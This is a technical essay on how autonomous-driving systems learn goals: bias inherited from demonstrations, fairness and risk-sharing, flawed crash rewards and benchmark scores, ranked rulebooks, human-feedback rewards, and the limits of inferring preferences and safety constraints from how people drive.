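A car trained on human driving might not copy drivers' unfair treatment of pedestrians. A company can require its cars to stop for anyone at a crosswalk, which would override whatever the network had learned about yielding. Lidar also records shape and distance rather than skin colour. To test for bias, researchers could run a policy through the same simulated crossing many times, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and count how often the car stopped. To detect the effect of location, they would need to compare real or simulated drives across a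 whole city.

### A program that copied biased selectors

One documented case of unfair treatment copied from human decisions comes from medical school admissions. Around 1980, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview. He studied how the school's selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until it agreed with them 90% to 95% of the time. Lowry and Macpherson reported in the British Medical Journal in 1988 that the program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record.

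The program inferred ethnic origin from surnames and places of birth, much as a driving policy might infer it from a neighbourhood. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or ethnic origin.

This was imitation learning done largely by hand, and the objective was to agree with the selectors. Removing the penalties for women and ethnic minorities would therefore have made the program appear to imitate the selectors less well.

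The case is strong evidence that a program can inherit discrimination from the decisions it copies. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in systems trained on sensor data. The program was also easier to inspect than a modern neural network, because investigators could examine how it used a surname. A network may spread the same effect over millions of numbers, so investigators usually have to test for it by comparing the network's decisions.

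### Inferring fairness from decisions

If unfairness can pass from teacher to learner, perhaps fairness can too. Blandin and Kash imagine a university admissions board with a reputation for fair decisions. Their method, FairIRL, uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the board values fairness, then trains a new system with the same priorities. A simple version of the reward function is

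$$R=w_1\,a-w_2\,|r_0-r_1|-w_3\,|t_0-t_1|$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the shares of the two groups that receive a favourable decision, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are those shares among qualified people only. The second term therefore penalises departures from demographic parity, and the third penalises departures from equal opportunity. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are what the method has to find.

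A board's choice between two policies can show how much weight it gives to the gap between $r_0$ and $r_1$. Suppose one policy is 85% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points, and another is 80% accurate with a gap of 2 points. If $w_1$ is 1 and we ignore the third term, the first policy scores $0.85-0.20\,w_2$ and the second scores $0.80-0.02\,w_2$, so a board that prefers the second must have a $w_2$ above about 0.28.

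FairIRL is given only the teacher's decisions, not the policies the teacher rejected, so it creates its own alternatives. It describes the teacher by 12 numbers, including accuracy and the rates for each group, and describes a random starting policy in the same way. It then finds the weights for these numbers that best separate the teacher from the random policy, and trains a new policy to maximise a reward with those weights. The new policy is added to the alternatives, and the process repeats until the method can barely distinguish the latest policy from the teacher. This took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments.

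The data include the true outcome that the teacher had to predict, such as a person's actual income. If the learner could use this outcome, the teacher's honest mistakes would look deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require the learner to make the same decision about two people who differ only in the outcome.

The researchers tested FairIRL on two datasets about people's incomes and one about Boston house prices, with race as the protected characteristic. All four teachers were programs, each designed to meet a particular fairness goal. The weights FairIRL found generally fitted those goals. For example, it gave demographic parity a high weight when the teacher had aimed for it. On new data of the same kind, FairIRL's policies matched the fairness of three teachers more closely than behaviour cloning did, and that of the fourth slightly less closely.

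The method's main advantage is that the weights can be reused in a new setting. Blandin and Kash inferred them from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train policies for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. These policies usually came closer than behaviour cloning to the results of the same fairness programs trained on Mississippi data. They also transferred weights from income prediction to house prices, which behaviour cloning cannot do because it learns decisions about only one kind of record.

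These results show that the method can recover a fairness goal from a teacher that has one, but not that it can find one in human decisions, which may be inconsistent or biased. Blandin and Kash assume that someone can demonstrate the kind of fairness wanted, and acknowledge that a biased teacher may pass on its bias. If they had applied FairIRL to the decisions of the selectors at St George's, it might well have inferred that the selectors cared little about equal treatment, then applied that preference at other schools. Different weights can also explain the same decisions, which is a general problem with inferring goals from behaviour. Other researchers try to avoid depending on a fair teacher by training systems to make decisions that are both more accurate and fairer than human ones.

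FairIRL also requires each person's group label during training, although the finished policy can run without it. Deleting race from a dataset may therefore make unfairness harder to correct, because nobody can then measure the gap between groups.

### How drivers divide risk among road users

Drivers also treat people differently by deciding who bears the risk. When a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving left or right makes one person safer and another less safe. Drivers have an obvious reason to favour themselves and their passengers. A single recording may show ordinary overtaking, even if drivers as a whole leave too much of the risk to cyclists.

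Behaviour cloning penalises an error by its size, regardless of who bears the risk. The squared error is 0.25 whether the policy drives half a metre closer to the cyclist than the teacher did or half a metre closer to the lorry, although the first mistake mainly endangers the cyclist and the second mainly endangers the people in the car.

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) proposes that a car should calculate how each possible path divides risk among road users. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner combines five principles: reducing the total risk, prioritising the person who is worst off, treating people equally, considering who is responsible for the danger, and keeping risks below an acceptable maximum. The paper tests the planner in 2,000 simulated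 scenarios.

The principles can favour different paths. The numbers in this example are invented and use an arbitrary unit of risk.

| Path | Risk to passengers | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Near the middle | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Close to the lorry | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

The path close to the cyclist has the lowest total risk. The middle path is best for whoever is worst off, since nobody has a risk above 6. The path close to the lorry spreads the risk most equally, but it is riskier than the middle path for both the passengers and the cyclist, perhaps because a collision with the lorry would throw the car into the cyclist.

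A planner that minimises the total risk plus a weight $w$ times the difference in risk chooses the path close to the cyclist if $w$ is below 0.2, the middle path if $w$ is between 0.2 and 2, and the path close to the lorry if $w$ is above 2. The path close to the lorry makes the risks more equal, but it also makes everyone less safe.

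## Why safe and fair driving is hard to write as a fitness function

The path that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner picks depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Engineers face the same problem whenever they try to write down the goals that demonstrations leave out, because a fitness function has to combine everything people want from a drive into one number. Much of the difficulty appears even with only two terms.

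### The price of a crash

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $C$ points per crash. If it crashes once every $k$ kilometres on average, its average score per kilometre is

$$1-\frac{C}{k}$$

A parked car scores 0, so driving scores higher whenever $k$ is larger than $C$. With $C=1{,}000$, a car that crashes every 1,100 km scores higher than a parked one.

Human drivers do far better than that. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a single driver's crash rate depends on the number of vehicles involved. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit, lists NHTSA's estimate of that number as 10.9 million, or one crash per 484,000 km for each vehicle. With $C=1{,}000$, driving therefore scores higher than parking even at a crash rate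 more than 480 times the human rate. If we use NSC's own estimate, which includes crashes not reported to the police, the human figure falls to about 228,000 km and the ratio is still more than 200.

The threshold matters when driving safely means covering less distance. If aggressive driving would take the car 60 km in an hour instead of 50, the extra 10 points would offset an additional 1% chance of a crash in that hour. An average American driver's chance of crashing in 50 km is about 1 in 9,700. The threshold doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, since a car that covers the same distance without crashing scores higher.

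The single penalty is also the same for a dented bumper as for a death. About one in 170 of the crashes in NHTSA's count was fatal. A car that avoided every fatal crash but had 1% more non-fatal crashes would score worse than before.

An engineer could raise $C$ to 484,000, so that driving beats parking only for a car at least as safe as the average driver. But an untrained agent might crash every kilometre and lose almost 484,000 points each time. Even if it improved to one crash per 100,000 km, it would still lose an average of 3.8 points per kilometre, so it would do better to stay parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that the agent can correctly learn that it is not yet safe enough to drive, and then stop improving because it no longer practises.

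A large penalty also makes the score noisy. At the human crash rate and with $C=484{,}000$, the score for one kilometre has a standard deviation of about 700 points, compared with the 1 point the car earns for progress. Estimating a policy's average score per kilometre to within a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 48 million km of driving, which is feasible only in simulation.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around the learning problem. Engineers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the agent improves. Neither method determines what the full value should be. With a penalty of 10 million, a car ten times as safe as the average driver would still score highest by staying parked. That might not make anyone safer, because the person who needed the trip might drive instead. The formula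 gives the parked car 0 points whatever that person does.

### What researchers have written

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined the reward functions of ten in detail. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the drive that crashed the higher total reward.

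In one of the ten, from 2019, the car lost 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. It therefore lost as many points by standing still for ten seconds as by crashing, and a crash also ended the run, so the car stopped losing points. The reward function that came with the CARLA simulator gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the maximum amount of damage. Wrecking the car cancelled out 0.02 millimetres of progress, and the car also lost whatever points it would have earned on the rest of the route.

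The two remaining functions ranked the crash last but still allowed a great deal of risk. One was for crossing a junction. The car earned 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 every fifth of a second, so a car that waited until the 20-second limit lost 1 point. If $p$ is the chance of crossing safely, and we ignore the few seconds that crossing takes, going beats waiting when

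$$p-10(1-p)>-1$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 9/11. A car that crashed on one attempt in six would outscore a car that waited.

Knox and colleagues converted these thresholds into kilometres per crash and compared them with a rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. None of the nine functions required driving as safe as that. The strictest still ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. These figures depend on assumptions about the length of each route, which was only about 40 metres for the strictest function. One of the nine functions came from a racing game. The functions were also used to train agents in simulation, where a lenient penalty helps an agent keep practising.

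The crash comparison is one of eight checks. Another is for rewards that encourage a particular way of driving instead of a good outcome, which Knox and colleagues found in 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalised lane changes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues also check for missing goals, since a function gives no value to anything it omits. They warn against adjusting the weights until the agent drives acceptably, because the result may suit only the situations the engineers watched. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the weights this way.

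The functions in this review are now old, but later reviews found the same basic form in newer ones. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most papers add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term gives the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some papers correct this, for instance by increasing the penalty with the square of the car's speed. Two penalise hard braking, which an emergency may require, and none adjusts its reward to driving context such as the weather or the type of road. Abouelazm and colleagues did not estimate how many crashes the newer functions allow, so we cannot tell from their review whether the weights have improved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes a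 weighted sum as typical, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the usual safety terms are too simple for real traffic.

Expressing every goal in money, as Knox and colleagues propose, would make the weights less arbitrary. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, so the risk of death in average driving costs about 8 cents per kilometre. An engineer can compare that with the cost of fuel and passengers' time, but it is much less clear what price to put on stopping less often for Black pedestrians.

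### A reward function from 2026

Some newer designs drop the weighted sum. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes an agent called DriveRL that learned to drive by trial and error in simulation. Five times a second, it received the reward

$$H+(1-D)\left(G+\frac{q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5\,q_6}{110}\right)$$

$H$ is a penalty for serious failures: −1 for a new collision, and for leaving the road, a penalty that starts from a base of −2 and depends on speed. The term $D$ is 1 if such a failure has ended the run and 0 otherwise, so a car that has just failed earns nothing else in that step. The car receives the bonus $G$ of 0.5 once, when it first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. Each factor from $q_1$ to $q_6$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one aspect of driving quality. A run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and perfect quality throughout adds up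 to 1 point.

The formula multiplies the six quality scores. If all six are 0.9, the product is 0.53, while the average would be 0.9. If five are 1 and one is 0, the product is 0, while the average would be 0.83. A smooth ride therefore cannot make up for serious speeding, although it could in a weighted sum. The drawback is that multiplying is just as harsh on unavoidable faults. If the car has to swerve into another lane to miss a cyclist and its lane score drops to 0, it earns no quality points in that step, however well it does on the other five scores.

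Multiplying the scores also doesn't remove the need to decide how much each goal matters. Cutting any one score by 10% cuts the product by 10%, whether it measures comfort or closeness to a collision. The designers can change this only by changing how they calculate the individual scores.

We can apply Knox and colleagues' comparison to this reward. We assume that all six scores stay at 1 until any crash, and that a collision ends the run. A car that stands still for 22 seconds earns 1 point, one that reaches its goal earns 1.5, and one that crashes halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, an improvement on most of the older functions. But driving earns more on average than standing still as long as more than three runs in four reach the goal. Training also counts later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, which raises that threshold to about five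 in six. The agent can still learn to avoid most collisions, because reaching the goal without one scores highest.

The simulated traffic also affects what an agent learns from a collision penalty. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *TreeIRL* that agents trained among simple cars that react to them may not learn to avoid being hit from behind. Agents trained among replayed recordings may become too cautious about it, because the replayed cars never brake for them. The same penalty can therefore produce a car that brakes too readily or too reluctantly.

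DriveRL's six scores cover lane crossing, the centreline, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. None of them measures fairness, and it would be hard to add one that did, because each score measures one moment of one drive and unequal treatment shows up only across many drives. Engineers could calculate the gap in treatment between groups over a large batch of drives and penalise the whole batch for it, but they would need to know each pedestrian's group. They could also reward the car for stopping for everyone waiting to cross, which would narrow the gap without group labels, at least for this kind of unfairness.

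The reward also leaves out red lights. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team added a term for them, and the agent then ran a red light that the human driver had obeyed in 2.03% of scenes, down from 3.88%. But the agent's scores also fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points out of 100 on all six versions of the nuPlan benchmark, which does not count red-light violations. A team that cared only about its benchmark ranking would have a reason to leave the term out.

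### Benchmark scores as fitness functions

Benchmarks like nuPlan influence what researchers build, so their scores act as fitness functions even when no agent trains on them directly. nuPlan tests a driving program in 15-second scenarios. It takes a weighted average of the program's scores for time to collision, distance covered, respect for the speed limit and comfort. It then multiplies that average by scores for avoiding collisions, staying within the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making at least some progress.

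NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, scores about four seconds of driving at a time. Its original score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where NC stands for no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. This combines the two approaches described above, since a serious failure can reduce the score to 0 while progress and comfort can partly make up for each other.

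Researchers also run the recorded human trajectories through these benchmarks, a procedure called log replay. On three sets of nuPlan scenarios, the human drivers score 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic also replays its recorded movements. Some of the lost points may reflect speeding or short gaps, but they could also come from measurement errors or from rules that a sensible driver would bend.

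When the other cars react instead, the human scores drop to 80.3, 68.8 and 75.9. Most of this drop occurs because the simulated cars no longer move as the real ones did and the recorded driver cannot respond to them, so it is weak evidence about human driving. An agent that beats log replay under these conditions does not necessarily drive better than a person who can respond to the traffic.

On NAVSIM, the human drivers score 94.8 overall. They get 100 for avoiding collisions, for staying on the road and for time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort, but only 87.5 for progress, which accounts for nearly all the missing points. The benchmark measures progress by comparing the distance a driver covers with the distance a rule-based planner could have covered. A driver who slows down outside a school and covers 70% of that distance would score 87.5 overall, even with full marks for everything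 else.

The formula also allows gains in progress to offset collisions. Raising progress from 87.5 to 92.5 adds about 2 points to the human score, enough to offset a complete failure in roughly one scenario in 47. The best version of DriveZero, the camera-based system that learns from DriveRL, scores 95.3 on NAVSIM. It beats the human drivers on progress but does slightly worse on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, so its higher total isn't evidence that it drives more safely.

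NAVSIM's second version adds traffic-light compliance and lane keeping to the score, among other things. It also excuses some violations when the human driver in the recording committed them too. This makes sense where the map is wrong or where the driver had to cross a line to pass a parked van. But it also excuses the program where the human was careless, so the human's lapses affect a score that was supposed to be independent of them.

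### Ranking the rules instead of weighing them

Engineers can avoid some of these trade-offs by ranking their goals. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, a method from Censi and colleagues that ranks a set of rules by priority. The planner measures how far each possible path breaks each rule, and breaking a more important rule outweighs any violation of less important ones. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, no amount of good lane keeping can make up for hitting a pedestrian. In the earlier experiment with the simulated pedestrian crossing, the pedestrian's safety likewise ranked above the limit on braking. Planners have used rulebooks successfully, even with only a few critical rules.

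A ranking can be too rigid, though. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line. If obeying the line ranks above making progress, the car waits behind the van until it leaves. If progress ranks higher, the car may cross solid lines whenever that saves time. People want the car to cross the line to pass the van when nobody is coming the other way, and the designers have to write that exception themselves.

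Small risks cause a similar problem. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of progress, so the car stays parked. This is the two-term formula with an infinite $C$. A related method, lexicographic ordering, deals with this by setting a threshold for each goal, so that the next goal counts once the risk is low enough. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which amounts to choosing an acceptable crash rate. Rulebooks have no explicit thresholds, but their designers still decide what counts as a violation, for example whether a headway rule requires 1.8 seconds or 3.

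Designers may also give two rules the same priority, such as protecting cyclists and protecting passengers. This may be fairer than ranking one group above the other, but it does not determine which path to take when every available path endangers one of them. Censi and colleagues' method lets engineers learn some or all of the priorities from data. If the data come from ordinary drivers, the ranking may reproduce those drivers' preference for their own safety.

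### Asking people which drive is better

People can often tell which of two drives is better without being able to write down why. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this. In its common form, people watch pairs of clips and choose the better one, and a network learns a reward $R$ that fits their choices. The usual model for the probability that someone prefers clip A to clip B is

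$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The agent then trains to maximise $R$.

Gavenski and colleagues see this as a way to include qualities that are difficult to put into a formula, and to let safety and ethics override performance. Their argument is plausible for behaviour people can see, because a rater can recognise that a car passed a cyclist too closely or approached a school too fast, even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

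Raters cannot see most of the risk in driving from a short clip. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in a ten-second clip, so at the human crash rate raters would see one crash in about 3.5 million clips. Crashes would be too rare for them to tell an average driver from one who crashes ten times as often, so they would have to judge by signs such as headway. A rater who normally follows 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead may see nothing wrong with a car that does the same. Engineers can also show raters simulated emergencies, which would help if the raters knew what a good response looked like.

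The result also depends on whom the engineers ask. Passengers may mark a car down for braking sharply at a crosswalk, while the pedestrian would welcome it. As Knox and colleagues point out, driving affects cyclists, residents and other people outside the car, and their interests can differ from one place to another. Fairness is even harder to judge this way, because two clips cannot show that a car stops less often for one group. Raters could compare summaries of thousands of drives instead, but someone would have to decide which groups to include.

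Engineers also cannot directly check a learned reward, because they would need the correct one for comparison. They can run Knox and colleagues' checks on it, such as confirming that it scores a crash lower than staying parked. Such a test would catch a gross error, but not a tolerance for short headways that the raters share.

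## Inferring the missing goals from what the teacher did

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from how people drive instead of from their opinions of clips. Researchers hope that drivers who care about safety reveal it in thousands of small choices, even if nobody could write the goal down.

The method can correct a teacher's occasional lapses, which it treats as errors, but it mistakes habitual lapses for preferences and reproduces them. A common version assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its reward. Suppose a driver keeps a headway of 2 seconds on 90% of trips and 0.8 seconds on the rest. The odds are 9 to 1, so the inferred reward for the longer headway is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An agent that maximises this reward always keeps 2 seconds, which makes it more careful than its teacher.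 If the driver instead keeps 0.8 seconds on 90% of trips, the same calculation favours 0.8, and the agent always tailgates.

### Many rewards for one driver

In an early paper on the method, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward $R$ belongs to this set if

$$E_{\pi_\psi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

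where $\pi_\psi$ is the teacher's policy and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The set is always large. A reward of 0 everywhere belongs to it, because no policy then does better than any other. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for the reward under which the teacher's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the learner a definite answer, but the choice comes from the designers and not from the driver.

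A wide range of crash penalties can fit the same recordings of a driver. Suppose that following the car ahead by 0.8 seconds instead of 2 gains a driver 0.2 points per trip and adds 0.001 to the probability of a crash. A driver who knows this keeps the 2-second gap if the crash penalty is more than 200 points, so penalties of 201 and 10 million points fit recordings of that driver equally well. If the driver keeps the 0.8-second gap, any penalty from 0 to 200 points fits.

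If drivers can be wrong about the risk, even the limit of 200 points no longer holds. One driver counts a crash as a loss of 100 points and correctly believes that the short headway adds 0.001 to the probability of a crash. Another counts a crash as a loss of 1,000 points but wrongly believes that the added probability is 0.0001. Both expect to lose 0.1 points, less than the 0.2 they gain, so both keep the short headway. If the second driver underestimates the risk tenfold at every headway, the two drivers always make the same choice, so their demonstrations are identical.

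But the two drivers need different cars. At the true probability, the second driver loses 1 point on average by keeping the short headway and gains only 0.2. A car that served this driver's goals would therefore keep a headway of 2 seconds, while one that served the first driver's goals would keep 0.8 seconds. Neither driver's figure necessarily includes injuries to people in other vehicles, so even a perfectly inferred reward might leave them out.

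An experiment could tell the drivers apart. If the government introduced a fine of 200 points for causing a crash, the first driver's expected loss would rise to 0.3 and that driver would back off. The second driver's would rise only to 0.12, which would not be enough to make that driver back off. Telling both drivers the true probability of a crash would make only the second back off. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that if people are noisily rational in a particular way, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments are enough to identify it. Ordinary driving data rarely contain such experiments, and we could infer little from them about the goals of a driver who tailgates out of habit and ignores both the fine and the statistics.

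### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers what a learner can infer about a person's preferences if it doesn't know how rational the person is. It describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

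The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy and any reward, some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward is. Tailgating is therefore compatible with enjoying risk, hating it or caring only about the colour of the car ahead. More recordings would not help, because the theorem applies even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

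Scientists often deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program also determines the driver's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum. In one, the driver has no preferences and just behaves this way. In another, the driver earns 1 point for doing exactly what they do in each situation, so nothing they do counts as a mistake.

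A sensible explanation might be that the driver values their life, overestimates their reflexes and gets impatient when late. It has to specify how strong each of these tendencies is, so it is probably longer than the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. They prove that each sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length in any reasonable programming language. For a driver who wants to avoid crashes and mostly succeeds, the opposite is a driver who wants to crash but plans so badly that it rarely happens.

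Inferring goals may still be possible despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and propose building a few of them into the learner. For example, assuming that drivers dislike crashing rules out the driver who wants to crash. This assumption does not distinguish the driver with a cost of 100 from the one with a cost of 1,000, because both dislike crashing. Telling them apart would require an assumption about how accurately people judge risk.

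Engineers could try to model human error in more detail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to capture the relationship between preferences and behaviour fully. Even a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about their goals, as Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*

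One study compared learners that assume people are pursuing a goal with learners that assume people are deliberately teaching it. Suppose someone walks along a pavement beside some grass, and the learner starts with a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show that it is allowed. After seeing the person take the pavement once, the first learner puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one third, and the second puts it at zero. In data from 60 people moving through small grids, the learner that assumed teaching did worse when people were not teaching, and no better even when they were. Most recorded drivers are not trying to teach anyone, so a learner that treated their short gaps to the car ahead as lessons would draw too strong a conclusion.

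Someone still has to choose the assumptions, and the choice can matter more than the data. In a master's thesis, Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, trained egoistic, prosocial and altruistic drivers for a simulated junction and mixed their demonstrations in equal parts. The learner inferred a reward from the mixture, but an extra term in its training pulled that reward towards

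$$\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{own}}+\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{social}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ scores the car's own progress and $r_{\text{social}}$ its effect on the traffic around it. The designer sets the angle $\alpha$.

| Designer's choice | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic, 0° | 29% | 55% |
| Prosocial, 45° | 23% | 46% |
| Altruistic, 90° | 11% | 1% |
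| No choice (plain inference) | 18% | 24% |

All four policies learned from the same demonstrations. The altruistic one had the fewest collisions mainly because it hardly moved. Koev planned to add malicious driving to the data but ran out of time, so it is unclear whether the designer's choice would protect an agent from dangerous teachers. The designer also has to write both scores by hand, which brings back some of the difficulties of writing a fitness function.

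### How people drive and how they want to be driven

People may not want a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and also changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale wobbles in the steering.

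On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), as measured by features such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns. Most preferred the style they thought was most like theirs (80% to 93%, depending on the task), but many failed to identify their own (46% to 67%). One student complained that a car "gave a lot of room" during a replay of that student's own driving.

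This is only modest evidence of a general preference for caution. Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. The difference was significant on two of the four tasks, and on one of the others the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The main test also treated each student's ratings on the four tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel hard braking.

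It is also unclear from the study why the students' preferences differed from their driving. The students may have misjudged the gaps they left, as the second driver in the crash example misjudged the risk. Or they may have wanted something different as passengers than as drivers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Either way, a reward inferred from the students' driving would not have matched what they wanted from the car. The researchers conclude that engineers need other kinds of input as well as demonstrations.

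A later study by Craig and Nojoumian at Florida Atlantic University, *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, suggests that the preference depends on the passenger. Unlike the other participants, those who at least somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that drove like them, with no significant difference in aggressiveness. If such people are the first to buy self-driving cars, customer feedback may do little to correct aggressive driving.

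### Extra care as a sign of danger

Drivers may reveal how bad they think an outcome would be by how much trouble they take to avoid it. Someone steering around a cliff may take the same path as someone steering around a puddle, but will probably go more slowly. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) built a method on this idea in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*.

The method was tested on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move can go wrong and send the player in a random direction. The player chooses a level of care $c$ for each move, and the move goes as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$. The player loses more points for choosing a higher $c$.

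A simplified calculation shows how much this choice can reveal. Suppose each level of care costs 1 point, a move that goes wrong beside the cliff has a one in four chance of sending the player over, and the fall costs $L$ points. The player wants to minimise

$$c+2^{-c}\times\frac{L}{4}$$

Each extra level halves the risk, so it is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than 1 point. A player who stops at level 3 must put $L$ between 32 and 64, and one who stops at level 8 must put it between 1,024 and 2,048. The path alone would show only that both players avoid the cliff.

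In the experiment, a standard method without levels of care learned from 10,000 computer-generated games. It found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. The new method, with 14 levels of care, learned how severe the penalty was from only 100 games by an optimal computer player. It also learned this from ten games played by one of the researchers, although the rewards it inferred varied considerably.

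The comparison is not entirely fair, because the standard method learned in a version of the grid where moves never went wrong. In the test with the computer player, the researchers also told the new method that the largest possible reward was 1,000, which may have helped it find a large penalty. A human player who knows the game well and sets a level of care for every move is also much easier to interpret than a driver. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that future work could infer care from the speed of people's actions.

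A careless teacher would mislead this method. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 1,500 points, but the player thinks a bad move is a tenth as likely to cause one as it really is. The player then stops at level 5 instead of 8, and a learner that assumes the player's beliefs are correct infers a penalty between 128 and 256 points. The method needs demonstrators who recognise danger and take more care when it matters. A driver who follows too closely on the motorway but slows down sharply near schools could teach it only about the danger near schools.

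### Limits that safe drivers share

Drivers have different destinations and preferences, but safe drivers all respect certain limits. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use this to infer the limits without knowing what each driver wanted. Their method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrated policy by numbers such as how much time it spends speeding or close to another car. It assumes each unknown limit is a ceiling on some weighted sum of these numbers.

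If two policies stay within such a ceiling, any mixture of them does too. Suppose one driver spends 1% of the time over the speed limit and 4% within a second of the car ahead, and another spends 5% and 2%. A policy halfway between them, with 3% and 3%, must be safe if both drivers are. A policy with 5% and 4% might not be. For example, if the true limit were that the two percentages add up to no more than 7, both drivers would meet it but this policy would not.

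CoCoRL therefore allows only policies whose numbers are a weighted average of the demonstrators' numbers. Lindner and colleagues prove that every such policy is safe if all the demonstrations are, even if the demonstrators pursued their goals badly. They also prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The agent then looks for the allowed policy that does best on its own task.

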